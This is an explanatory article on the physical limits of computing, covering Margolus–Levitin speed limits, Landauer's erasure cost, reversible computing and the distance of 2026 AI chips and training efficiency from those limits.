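4. Start the 1 as a wave packet, a superposition of many neighbouring positions, spread across the whole opening stretch of idle gates and moving forward. None of the real gates has acted yet in any part of the packet.
5. Wait until the packet has crossed the real gates and reached the closing stretch. All the real gates have now acted, and the data qubits hold the answer.

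The packet is as wide as the whole stretch of real gates, so it has to travel about that distance before it stops overlapping with its original position and reaches a state orthogonal to its first. It therefore goes through only about three mutually orthogonal states over the whole computation, whether there are a thousand gates or a billion.

A broad packet also has very little energy. As G grows, the packet's average energy falls in proportion to 1/G² and the running time grows in proportion to G², so their product stays the same. Jordan's worked example, which has 2G idle gates at each end, implies a total running time of about 46 times h/(4E), so a million gates would take about as long as 46 flips at that energy. The answer is right at least 88% of the time. Most failures come from parts of the packet that lag behind, and longer idle stretches would make these failures rarer.

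A single clock controls all the gates, so they always act in the right order, even though the time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain.

The counterexample is consistent with the Margolus–Levitin theorem because the machine still takes longer than h/(4E) to reach an orthogonal state, though it does a great deal of computing before then. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) describes a related loophole on a much smaller scale, in which one qubit uses non-orthogonal states to solve a problem faster than the limit for classical hardware.

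*A Margolus–Levitin speed limit for observables* (Nasr, 2026) helps explain why small steps can take so little energy. For a system with constant forces, the energy multiplied by the time needed to shift a measurement's average result has a minimum proportional to the square of the shift. A shift one tenth as large can therefore take as little as a hundredth of the energy in the same time. Nasr agrees with Jordan that average energy alone does not limit computing speed.

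### What would restore a limit

Jordan's machine is fast relative to its energy, but not necessarily in absolute terms. If the forces between its qubits have a fixed strength, the basic version applies fewer gates per second as G grows, though its energy falls even faster. A second version keeps a constant clock speed while its energy spread shrinks, but its average energy is not close to the lowest level. Both versions would need ever stronger forces for their clock speed to grow without limit. Jordan left open whether any design could avoid this, and whether such low-energy machines could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

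Two more assumptions are enough to restore a limit. Suppose that no signal travels faster than v and that a cubic metre can hold at most ρ qubits. Neighbouring qubits are then about ρ^(−1/3) metres apart, and a gate that acts on two of them takes at least roughly

ρ^(−1/3) / v seconds.

A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to pass between qubits a fifth of a nanometre apart, which is about the distance between atoms in a solid. If all 10²⁵ nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter worked in pairs, with each pair performing one gate in that time, they would perform nearly 10⁴³ gates per second. This is far below Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, so Jordan's loophole does not allow computers made of atoms to exceed that limit.

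Denser matter is harder to assess. The physics of black holes suggests that a region can hold at most about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. Jordan doubted that this limit can be used to derive a maximum density of qubits, and from that a speed limit, because the idea of two qubits being neighbours may break down at that scale.

Reilly and Lloyd still count a system's operations as at most 4Et/h in a time t. This is reasonable for a classical computer, where a logical operation that changes a bit also takes the machine to an orthogonal state, but it is not a theorem about every possible computer.

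### An energy limit for quantum search

Energy can still limit particular tasks, even when a machine passes through few orthogonal states. A classical computer searching for an n-bit secret key may have to test all 2ⁿ possibilities. Grover's quantum algorithm needs only about 2^(n/2) steps. It starts from an equal superposition of all the keys and gradually turns this into the right one. In one form of the search, the computer reaches a nearly orthogonal state only once, so the Margolus–Levitin bound barely constrains how much energy it needs.

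Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, found a stricter limit for a closed machine that carries its own power source. To find the key with probability P in a time t, it needs an amount of work of at least

W = √(2ⁿP − 1) × h/(2πt).

The limit depends on the highest energy level the computation uses, not on the average energy. Riedinger also described a design that very nearly reaches this limit, so the formula can't be improved much.

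By this limit, a quantum computer with a 6.5-kilowatt supply could in principle find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond. A classical computer that erases information as it works would have less than a 1% chance of finding it in five years, even with the 65-megawatt supply of a large data centre. With 65 megawatts, a quantum computer at the limit could find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second, so doubling the key length, which is often recommended as protection against quantum computers, would not restore the original level of protection. That would take 394 bits. These figures assume that the machine has a ready-made way to recognize the right key, which greatly favours the attacker.

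The formula also applies to a quantum version of Bremermann's Earth-sized computer. Using all of the Earth's mass as energy for ten billion years, it could search all combinations of about 618 yes-or-no variables, twice the 309 possible with blind classical search. Adding two variables still doubles the energy or time required.

### Energy held and energy used

The energy in the Margolus–Levitin bound is the energy a system has while it is changing, which it does not necessarily use up. As Lloyd points out, a computer could in principle draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards. A machine's power consumption depends on its design.

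*Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) proposes a computer with a quantum control system that could run ordinary algorithms. With the same power consumption, it would run quadratically faster than a computer with conventional control. Only a relatively small part of the machine would need to be quantum.

A computer that saves energy does not always save time. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (2026) compares the quantum Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies in a signal, with the standard classical method. The quantum version becomes faster at 57 qubits, where about 1,600 quantum gates do the work of 8 × 10¹⁸ classical operations. It starts to use less energy at a smaller size than that, because a quantum gate's disadvantage against a classical operation is smaller in energy than in time. (It leaves its result in a superposition, however, so reading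 out every frequency would take many runs.)

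## How much heat must computation give off?

A computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Landauer's principle sets the minimum at kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Steps that erase nothing have no such minimum, but a machine must perform them slowly to keep the heat low.

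In 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a computer has to give off heat at all (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*). Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, gave an answer in 1961.

### Why erasure gives off heat

Erasing a bit means setting a memory to a standard value, usually 0, by a procedure that works whatever the memory held before. This turns two possible states of the memory into one. Under the laws of motion, different starting states of a closed system always lead to different end states, so the difference between an old 0 and an old 1 can't vanish. It passes into the surroundings as a slightly different pattern of motion among their atoms, and random motion of atoms is heat.

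Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, derive the amount from entropy, which for a system with W equally likely states is k ln W:

1. Before the erasure, the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2.
2. Afterwards it certainly holds 0, so its entropy is k ln 1, which is zero.
3. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average. The surroundings must therefore gain at least k ln 2.
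4. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

This minimum is an average over the two starting values. A procedure can waste very little energy on one of them, but only by wasting more on the other. If q₀ and q₁ are the average amounts it wastes when the memory starts at 0 and at 1, the philosopher of physics Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, proves that

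e^(−q₀/kT) + e^(−q₁/kT) ≤ 1.

A procedure that wastes 0.1 kT on a 0 must waste at least 2.35 kT on a 1. This trade-off is worthwhile if nearly all the bits are 0. For a memory that holds 0 in 95% of cases, the best procedure wastes only 0.2 kT on average.

Some ordinary logic gates erase information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate erases nothing, because its input is always the opposite of its output. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) counts the bits a gate discards as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs. An AND gate has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so it discards one bit.

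### Heat as a speed limit

A machine that can shed P watts can erase at most P / (kT ln 2) bits per second. At 300 kelvin this is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second for each watt. (Present chips get nowhere near it, because they give off far more than the minimum.)

Cooling the machine raises the ceiling only if its surroundings are colder too. The minimum heat is proportional to temperature, so in liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, it is about a quarter of its value at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, and the work of pumping also turns into heat. Even a perfect refrigerator releases 300/77 joules into the room for every joule it removes, which exactly cancels the gain.

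A machine in outer space has very cold surroundings but can lose heat only by radiating it. A black surface at temperature T radiates power in proportion to T⁴, while the minimum heat from erasing a bit is proportional to T, so the maximum number of bits the machine can erase per second is proportional to T³. At 300 kelvin, each square metre of surface radiates about 460 watts, enough for up to 1.6 × 10²³ erasures per second. At 30 kelvin, each erasure could release a tenth as much heat, so the machine could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, but only a thousandth as many per second.

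### Testing the principle

For half a century nobody tested the principle directly, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure. Physicists eventually solved this problem by tracking a small object and calculating the heat from its path and the forces acting on it.

In the first test, in 2012, Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser beam that jumped rapidly between two spots created two traps. A bead in the left trap stood for 0, and a bead in the right trap for 1. The erasure had three stages:

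1. The researchers dimmed the laser over one second. This lowered the energy barrier between the traps from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, low enough for the bead to cross.
2. They moved the container sideways at a steadily increasing speed, so that the water pushed the bead towards the left trap.
3. They stopped the container and brightened the laser again to restore the barrier.

They repeated this a few hundred times for each duration. The average heat fell as the push lasted longer, and a fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. Some runs gave off less than the limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random kicks from the water happened to push the bead the right way.

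The erasure sometimes failed because the barrier was still low when the push ended, which let the bead escape. At most about 95% of runs ended with the bead in the left trap. To estimate the heat a perfect erasure would give off, the researchers averaged over only the runs in which the bead was on the correct side when the push ended.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) avoided this problem in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* by using a trap that held the particle without laser beams. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera photographed a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, a computer calculated the force that two real traps would exert on it at that position, and electrodes applied that force. The researchers could therefore give the simulated traps any shape, including one with a barrier of 13 kT that the particle almost never crossed by accident.

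Full erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the limit of long cycles. In a control, the researchers lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the traps to one side, so the particle could end up in either trap and the two possible states were not merged. This required only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most convincing part of the experiment because it shows that the energy is needed to merge the two states, not to manipulate the particle.

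### The cost of haste

Both groups had to extrapolate to very slow erasure, because a quick erasure takes more work. Dragging a bead a distance d through water in a time τ requires a speed of d/τ. The drag force is proportional to the speed, so it equals γd/τ for some constant γ. Multiplying this force by the distance gives the heat, γd²/τ, which doubles when the time is halved.

The average work for a slow erasure is therefore

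kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where B is a time that depends on the memory and on how the experimenter operates it. (All the work becomes heat, since the memory's energy is on average the same at the end as at the start.) In the bead experiment B was about 8 seconds, so an 8-second erasure took about 1.7 kT. Because the friction heat grows with d², a memory whose two states are half as far apart can be four times as fast for the same extra work.

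Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work needed to erase memories of this kind if the experimenter can shape the traps at will. The extra work is still proportional to 1/τ, but B can be up to four times smaller when the erasure is very fast. The experimenter then only has to push the particle just over the boundary, and it can settle into the middle of the correct trap later. This push covers half the distance and loses a quarter as much energy to friction. The bead experiment used 5.7 times the minimum extra work, and the feedback trap used 3.1 times. The ideal procedures require sudden jumps in the forces, which an experimenter could only approximate.

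The water in these experiments stops a particle almost as soon as nothing is pushing it. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, tested a memory that keeps moving. It is a microscopic cantilever, like a diving board, that vibrates in air 1,090 times a second and takes about 2 milliseconds to settle (its relaxation time). They used electric forces to give it two stable positions, with an energy barrier of 12.5 kT between them.

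The researchers used neural networks to find the best erasure procedures. Each network set the shape of the two traps from moment to moment, and a genetic algorithm kept the networks that erased most reliably with the least work in a simulation of the cantilever. The researchers then ran these procedures on the real device. For erasures that took much longer than the relaxation time, the procedures performed about as well as a simple one designed by hand, and the work followed the usual formula.

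| Experiment | Memory | Work for very slow erasure | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Glass bead in water | 0.72 kT | about 8 seconds |
| Jun and colleagues | Fluorescent particle in water | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT | about 21 seconds |
| Barros and colleagues | Cantilever in air | 0.63 ± 0.1 kT | about 4 milliseconds |

Below the relaxation time, the work grew much more slowly than the formula predicts. It stayed close to a theoretical minimum of

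kT (1 + B′/τ),

with B′ about 1 millisecond, a quarter of B. For an erasure that lasts one vibration (0.92 milliseconds), the slow formula gives 4.9 kT and this minimum is 2.1 kT. The learned procedures failed between once in a hundred and once in a thousand attempts, at speeds where the simple procedure was useless.

The 1 replaces ln 2 because the air has no time to carry heat away, so squeezing two states into one warms the cantilever, which makes the squeezing take more work. The rest of the formula comes from a thought experiment in which an ideal operator reads the bit, leaves it alone if it is already correct, and otherwise moves the cantilever across at a constant speed. Faster erasure still gives off more heat in this regime, but the increase is smaller. The researchers do not claim that their procedures are the best possible.

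Static RAM, a common type of memory, may be an exception to the pattern of extra heat rising in proportion to speed. A static RAM cell, which chips use for their fastest memory, needs a constant power supply to hold its bit, so it gives off heat even while idle. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, simulated such a cell and found that faster erasure released less heat in total, because the cell wasted power for less time. The heat levelled off at a few kT for the fastest erasures, and Landauer's minimum still applies to the cell. Making an erasure ten times faster required only about 0.07 volts more on one of the control wires. The model leaves out many practical problems, such as imperfect control of the voltages, but it shows that the pattern is not a universal law.

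### The shortest possible erasure

Chips already switch far faster than cantilevers, which raises the question of how small B can be. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, studied a bit stored as the presence or absence of a single electron on a quantum dot, a tiny island of semiconductor. Electrons can hop between the dot and a large reservoir. A stronger link to the reservoir lets the dot settle faster, but turning the link on and off also takes work, so B cannot shrink to zero. With the best procedure, B is 2.58 ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

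At 300 kelvin, ħ/kT is about 25 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet suggest that this is roughly the shortest time in which anything can erase a bit. If so, a device at room temperature could erase at most about 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, and a colder device fewer. The Margolus–Levitin bound gives a similar figure, 40 femtoseconds, for flipping a bit with an energy of kT. Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet's limit is unproven, because their calculation covers only one model and assumes that the erasure takes much longer than 25 femtoseconds.

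### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could carry out any computation without erasing anything, and so escape Landauer's minimum. (The French mathematician Yves Lecerf had proved a similar result ten years earlier.)

Reversible computers are built from gates whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs. A Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

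A program made of such gates fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would release the heat after all. Bennett's solution was to tidy up by computing backwards:

1. Run the program with reversible gates, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the first stage in reverse, which turns all the intermediate results back into blank memory.

The method leaves only the input and the answer. It takes about twice as many steps and needs a lot of memory while it runs. Demaine and colleagues worked out these requirements for particular programs. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest routes between every pair of V places, stores about V² numbers and overwrites them about V³ times in total. The reversible version overwrites nothing but must store about V³ numbers. For 1,000 places, that is a billion numbers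 instead of a million.

A partly reversible program can be a better compromise. For a related method that uses matrix multiplication, Demaine and colleagues found a version that erases about V times fewer bits than the ordinary one while using roughly the same time and memory. Some programs need no compromise. For example, a reversible search through a network can take about as much time and memory as an ordinary search.

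### Why a reversible computer has to run slowly

Escaping Landauer's minimum does not remove friction. In an electronic circuit, the equivalent of friction is resistance. Suppose that a step moves an electric charge q through a resistance R in a time τ. The current is q/τ, the heat per second is the current squared times R, and over the whole step this adds up to

q²R/τ.

The loss has the form a/τ, like the drag on the bead, so a step that takes ten times as long gives off a tenth of the heat. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment of this kind, in which moving charge through a resistor without erasing information released much less heat than kT ln 2.

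Slowing down a real circuit reduces the energy each step loses to resistance but increases the energy it loses to leakage. Total loss is lowest at the speed where the two are equal. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), making this minimum loss N times smaller requires steps N times as long and, if the resistance stays the same, a leakage rate N² times lower.

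The a/τ rule may have exceptions. In a perfectly isolated quantum system, the loss can fall exponentially as the steps get longer. But *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) cites simulations in which the a/τ rule holds again once the system can exchange heat with its surroundings, as any real computer does.

### Many slow devices or a few fast ones

The a/τ rule has a useful consequence for a machine with a limit on its heat. Suppose that n identical devices share a total power P, and that each takes a time τ per step. Each step loses a/τ, and each device takes 1/τ steps per second, so the devices together give off na/τ² watts. Setting this equal to P gives the shortest step the machine can afford:

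τ = √(na/P).

Its throughput is n/τ, which is

√(nP/a).

With four times as many devices on the same power, each device has to run at half its former speed, but total throughput doubles. Quadrupling the power while keeping the original number of devices would also double throughput, and would halve the time per step.

For example, a reversible device might lose kT ln 2 per step when its steps take a nanosecond. One watt could run 3.5 × 10¹¹ of these devices, for a total of 3.5 × 10²⁰ steps per second. An irreversible machine that erased a bit at every step could do at most the same number on one watt. With a hundred times as many devices on the same watt, the reversible machine would reach 3.5 × 10²¹ steps per second, ten times the irreversible limit. However, each step would take 10 nanoseconds, so a chain of a billion serial steps would take ten seconds instead of one.

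Under a heat limit, many slow devices do more total work than a few fast ones. Serial work, however, finishes soonest on a few devices that run as fast as they can without overheating.

Ordinary erasure follows the same pattern when most of its heat comes from erasing quickly. That extra heat, kTB/τ per erasure, has the same form as a/τ, so throughput again grows with the square root of the number of devices. Throughput levels off as the machine approaches P / (kT ln 2) erasures per second, because slowing down can't reduce the heat per erasure below Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2.

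A machine's size also affects how fast it can compute, because it sheds heat through its surface but can fill its whole volume with devices. If it becomes ten times as wide, its surface grows 100-fold and its volume 1,000-fold. An irreversible machine at Landauer's limit could erase 100 times as many bits per second. By the square-root rule, a reversible machine could take about 316 times as many steps per second, though each device would run at about a third of its former speed. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* derives this scaling as an upper limit.

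### Norton's objections

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued for many years that this whole theory rests on a mistake. *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2013) objects to the assumption that molecular processes can come as close as we like to being reversible. Molecules jitter, so a step pushed forward only slightly is about as likely to slip back as to finish, and completing it takes a stronger push. According to Norton's earlier note, *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2010), a process has to use up kT ln 20, or about 3 kT, to make its finished state about 20 times as likely as its starting state, whether or not it erases anything.

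A minimum of 3 kT of heat per step would make little difference to a machine that erases a bit at every step, since that is only about four times Landauer's minimum. It would limit reversible computing much more. Adding devices and running them more slowly would stop helping once the machine reached 8 × 10¹⁹ steps per second per watt.

Myrvold replies that jitter does not prevent a process from being nearly reversible on average. If an experimenter changes the forces on a particle slowly enough, the particle has time to move throughout the space available to it at every stage. The work may vary a lot from run to run, but the average work can come as close as desired to the amount the experimenter would recover by running the process in reverse. Myrvold agrees with Norton that if all molecular processes were as wasteful as Norton believes, Landauer's principle would be true but would put no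 further restriction on computers.

The feedback trap experiment supports Myrvold here. Its control cycle, with no erasure, took about 0.05 kT of work, far less than 3 kT. But that figure includes only the work done on the particle, not the energy used by the camera, the computer and the electrodes. Myrvold's proof also treats the controls as external and leaves out their heat. So neither the experiment nor the proof shows that a complete machine, including whatever drives its steps, could run on so little energy.

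Norton also objects to the derivation itself. In *Some Like It Hot*, an exchange of letters with the physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan, he argues that it assigns the wrong entropy to a memory. A memory with an unknown bit is still in one definite state, and our ignorance of the bit does not make the memory hotter or more disordered. This seems a fair criticism of the short derivation from k ln 2. It does not affect Myrvold's inequality, which assumes nothing about how likely each starting value is and requires only that one procedure turn both values into 0.

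Another dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Bennett argued that the demon fails because it must eventually erase its memory, which releases at least as much entropy as the sorting removed. John Earman and Norton objected that this is circular, since Landauer's principle itself depends on the second law. *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett's reply to the critics, calls this the objection with the greatest merit. The circularity is a problem for anyone using the principle to defend the second law, but not for a speed limit, which needs only that the second law is true. Ladyman and Robertson (2013) argue in *Landauer Defended* that a machine that beat Landauer's limit could be used to break the second law.

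In *Too Good to be True*, Norton (2025) still maintains that the successful results in this field are ordinary thermodynamics under new names. Even if that is right, erasing information must still give off a minimum amount of heat. It is less clear how much heat driving a reversible machine must give off, but this may be a smaller problem than 3 kT per step suggests. One clock can drive many devices at once, so if the clock had to give off 3 kT per tick and drove a billion devices, each device's share would be only three billionths of kT per tick.

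## How far is today's hardware from the physical limits?

A data centre that runs Nvidia's 2026 chips on one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, can perform roughly 10²² arithmetic operations per second. The estimated ceiling for present transistor technology is about 300 times that rate, and Landauer's limit would allow a few million times that rate.

| | Operations per joule | Operations per second on one gigawatt |
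|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Rubin chips (2026) | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Estimated ceiling for present transistors | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin, if each operation erases ten bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ |

The operations in the first two rows use 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Neural networks still work well at this low precision, and lower-precision arithmetic takes less energy.

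### The chips of 2026

The first row comes from the specifications that Nvidia publishes for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips. At its peak it would perform 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. (Nvidia also gives a figure of 2 × 10²¹, but that counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.)

Even the lower figure is probably optimistic. The power supply averages 2,500 watts per chip, and CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page from a cloud provider, lists a single chip's power draw as 2,300 watts. That leaves only 200 watts per chip for the other processors, the network and the cooling, so the chips probably can't all run at full power at once. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports that Nvidia's power management lets operators install up to 40% more chips on the same supply. Without the extra chips, the data centre would perform about 10¹³ operations per joule.

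Moving data lowers the real rate further. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the energy needed to fetch one bit from a separate memory chip at about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), enough for more than 30 operations on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia says the constraint on modern AI work is whether memory and communication can keep up with the arithmetic.

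### The ceiling for present transistors

CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. To estimate its ceiling, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu added up the least energy that a 4-bit operation could take:

1. **Switching.** A transistor stores its state behind an energy barrier. If the barrier were as low as Landauer's minimum, random heat would keep flipping the transistor, so a reliable one needs roughly 10 to 350 times as much energy. An ordinary chip turns all of this into heat at every switch. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, but control circuits could raise that to 3,000. The middle of these ranges gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.
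2. **Wiring.** Each switch also charges a short wire, which takes an energy proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. The wires could shrink from about 240 nanometres per transistor to somewhere between 13 and 190, and the voltage could fall from 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. The charge that a given length of wire holds per volt has barely changed since 2007, but the estimate allows for up to a tenfold improvement. The middle of the ranges again gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule.
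3. **Leakage.** A little current flows through a transistor even when it is off. With an older type of transistor, this would waste 520 watts in a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 with 80 billion transistors. Newer types cut the loss to about a hundredth of a watt, which is small enough to ignore.

They then drew random values from all the ranges many times and calculated the total energy for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. This is lower than either figure above because the energies used for switching and wiring add up, and a high value for either one makes up most of the total.

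The H100 performed 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much work as multiplying 4-bit ones, so the ceiling for 16-bit operations is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, or 207 times what the H100 achieved.

This is an engineering limit that applies only to conventional chips. The estimate leaves out analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, optical connections and reversible logic. Energy was not the main cost of computing in 2023, when an H100 sold for about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

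### Progress since 2023

Rubin performs about 11 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 performed 16-bit ones, but nearly all of that gain comes from using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin performs about 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, only about a quarter more than the H100. The actual gain is larger if Rubin draws less than its full 2,300 watts on 16-bit work. Graphics chips had previously doubled their efficiency at a fixed number format about every 2.7 years.

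Progress on 4-bit arithmetic has been faster. Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, performed 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second on 1,000 to 1,400 watts. Rubin performs 3.5 × 10¹⁶ and is 1.5 to 2 times as energy-efficient.

The gap to the ceiling is therefore still about 170-fold for 16-bit numbers and about 310-fold for 4-bit ones. Chipmakers also can't keep using fewer bits per number for much longer, since every number needs at least one.

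### Landauer's limit and Lloyd's kilogram

The figure of ten erased bits per operation comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 2025 Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* An operation on 8-bit numbers takes two of them and returns one, so it erases at least eight bits. The estimate of ten includes a small allowance for intermediate steps.

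Real circuits erase far more than the ten bits per operation that Forethought assumes. If each of the 30 to 3,000 switches in a 4-bit operation erased one bit, Landauer's limit would allow between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is four to six orders of magnitude above Rubin, compared with six and a half under Forethought's assumption. A circuit could get down to ten erasures only by undoing its intermediate results instead of erasing them, which would make it partly reversible.

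Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, needs a separate comparison because it depends on the energy a machine contains, not the power it uses. It is about 4 × 10²⁸ times the rate of the whole data centre. Heat would stop an ordinary machine far below that rate. Even Lloyd's more modest design, which keeps its atoms intact, would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, over 150 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

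### Reversible chips

Engineers have built reversible chips only as prototypes. In the late 1990s a group at MIT made Pendulum, a small processor with fully reversible logic. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing produced a test chip designed to recover some of the energy used in an arithmetic circuit.

These chips save energy by moving electric charge gradually and returning its energy to the power supply, whereas ordinary chips lose that energy as heat. The technique is hard to combine with existing designs because, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu note, chipmakers would have to redesign their devices substantially to keep signals synchronized.

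Reversible logic could become useful long before any chip approaches Landauer's limit. A Rubin chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per 4-bit operation, which is 25 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. A chip that recovered 90% of its energy would be ten times as efficient, even if it erased just as many bits. But it would have to run more slowly, so a data centre would need more chips to use the same power.

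### How much room is left?

Better chips are one of several ways to improve AI. Forethought's note adds up how much growth is possible from several sources, measured in effective compute, which counts a software improvement as if it were extra hardware. If a new program gets the same result with a tenth as many operations, effective compute has grown tenfold.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left |
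|---|---|
| Chips, within present technology | 2 |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 (including those 2) |
| Energy, from sunlight on Earth | 5 |
| Software | 13 |

The total is 24 orders of magnitude, or 33 if space-based solar panels captured all the Sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues call the note rough and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. The first figure repeats the 200-fold ceiling for CMOS, so it is not independent evidence.

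The energy figure starts from an estimate that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase humanity's energy supply about 3,000-fold. The solar estimate is very generous. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so a 3,000-fold increase would mean capturing about a third of that sunlight. Capturing 3% would still be an enormous project, and would reduce the room for growth from five orders of magnitude to four.

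The software figure is the largest and the least certain. It has two parts:

1. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought expected GPT-6, then a future model, to need 10²⁹ operations for its training, by assuming that compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the two learned equally much, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient.
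2. Software could also learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, often from poor material, and evolution had to design brains within biological constraints. Forethought put the possible gain at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.

Together these give 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle. The first part now looks too large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. If such a model can do what Forethought expected of GPT-6, it is only two orders behind the brain, and the middle estimate falls from 13 to 10. Software progress that AI companies have made since the note came out may account for some of that drop.

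*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the Claude figure includes training after the initial stage. A reply there adds that the figure covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

### Why software escapes these limits

Limits on operations don't fix how much each operation achieves, as the librarian who outdid an Earth-sized computer showed.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly AI software improves. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, and fitted the formula

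C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same training method at several sizes, so differences in capability came from compute alone. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

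e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Three years at this pace would multiply effective compute by about 216, slightly more than all the improvement still possible in CMOS chips when the H100 was new. But the estimate is very uncertain. The three generations of Llama give very different values of k, and the yearly factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that also uses compute, in which models practise tasks and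 learn from the results. Kaplan believes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

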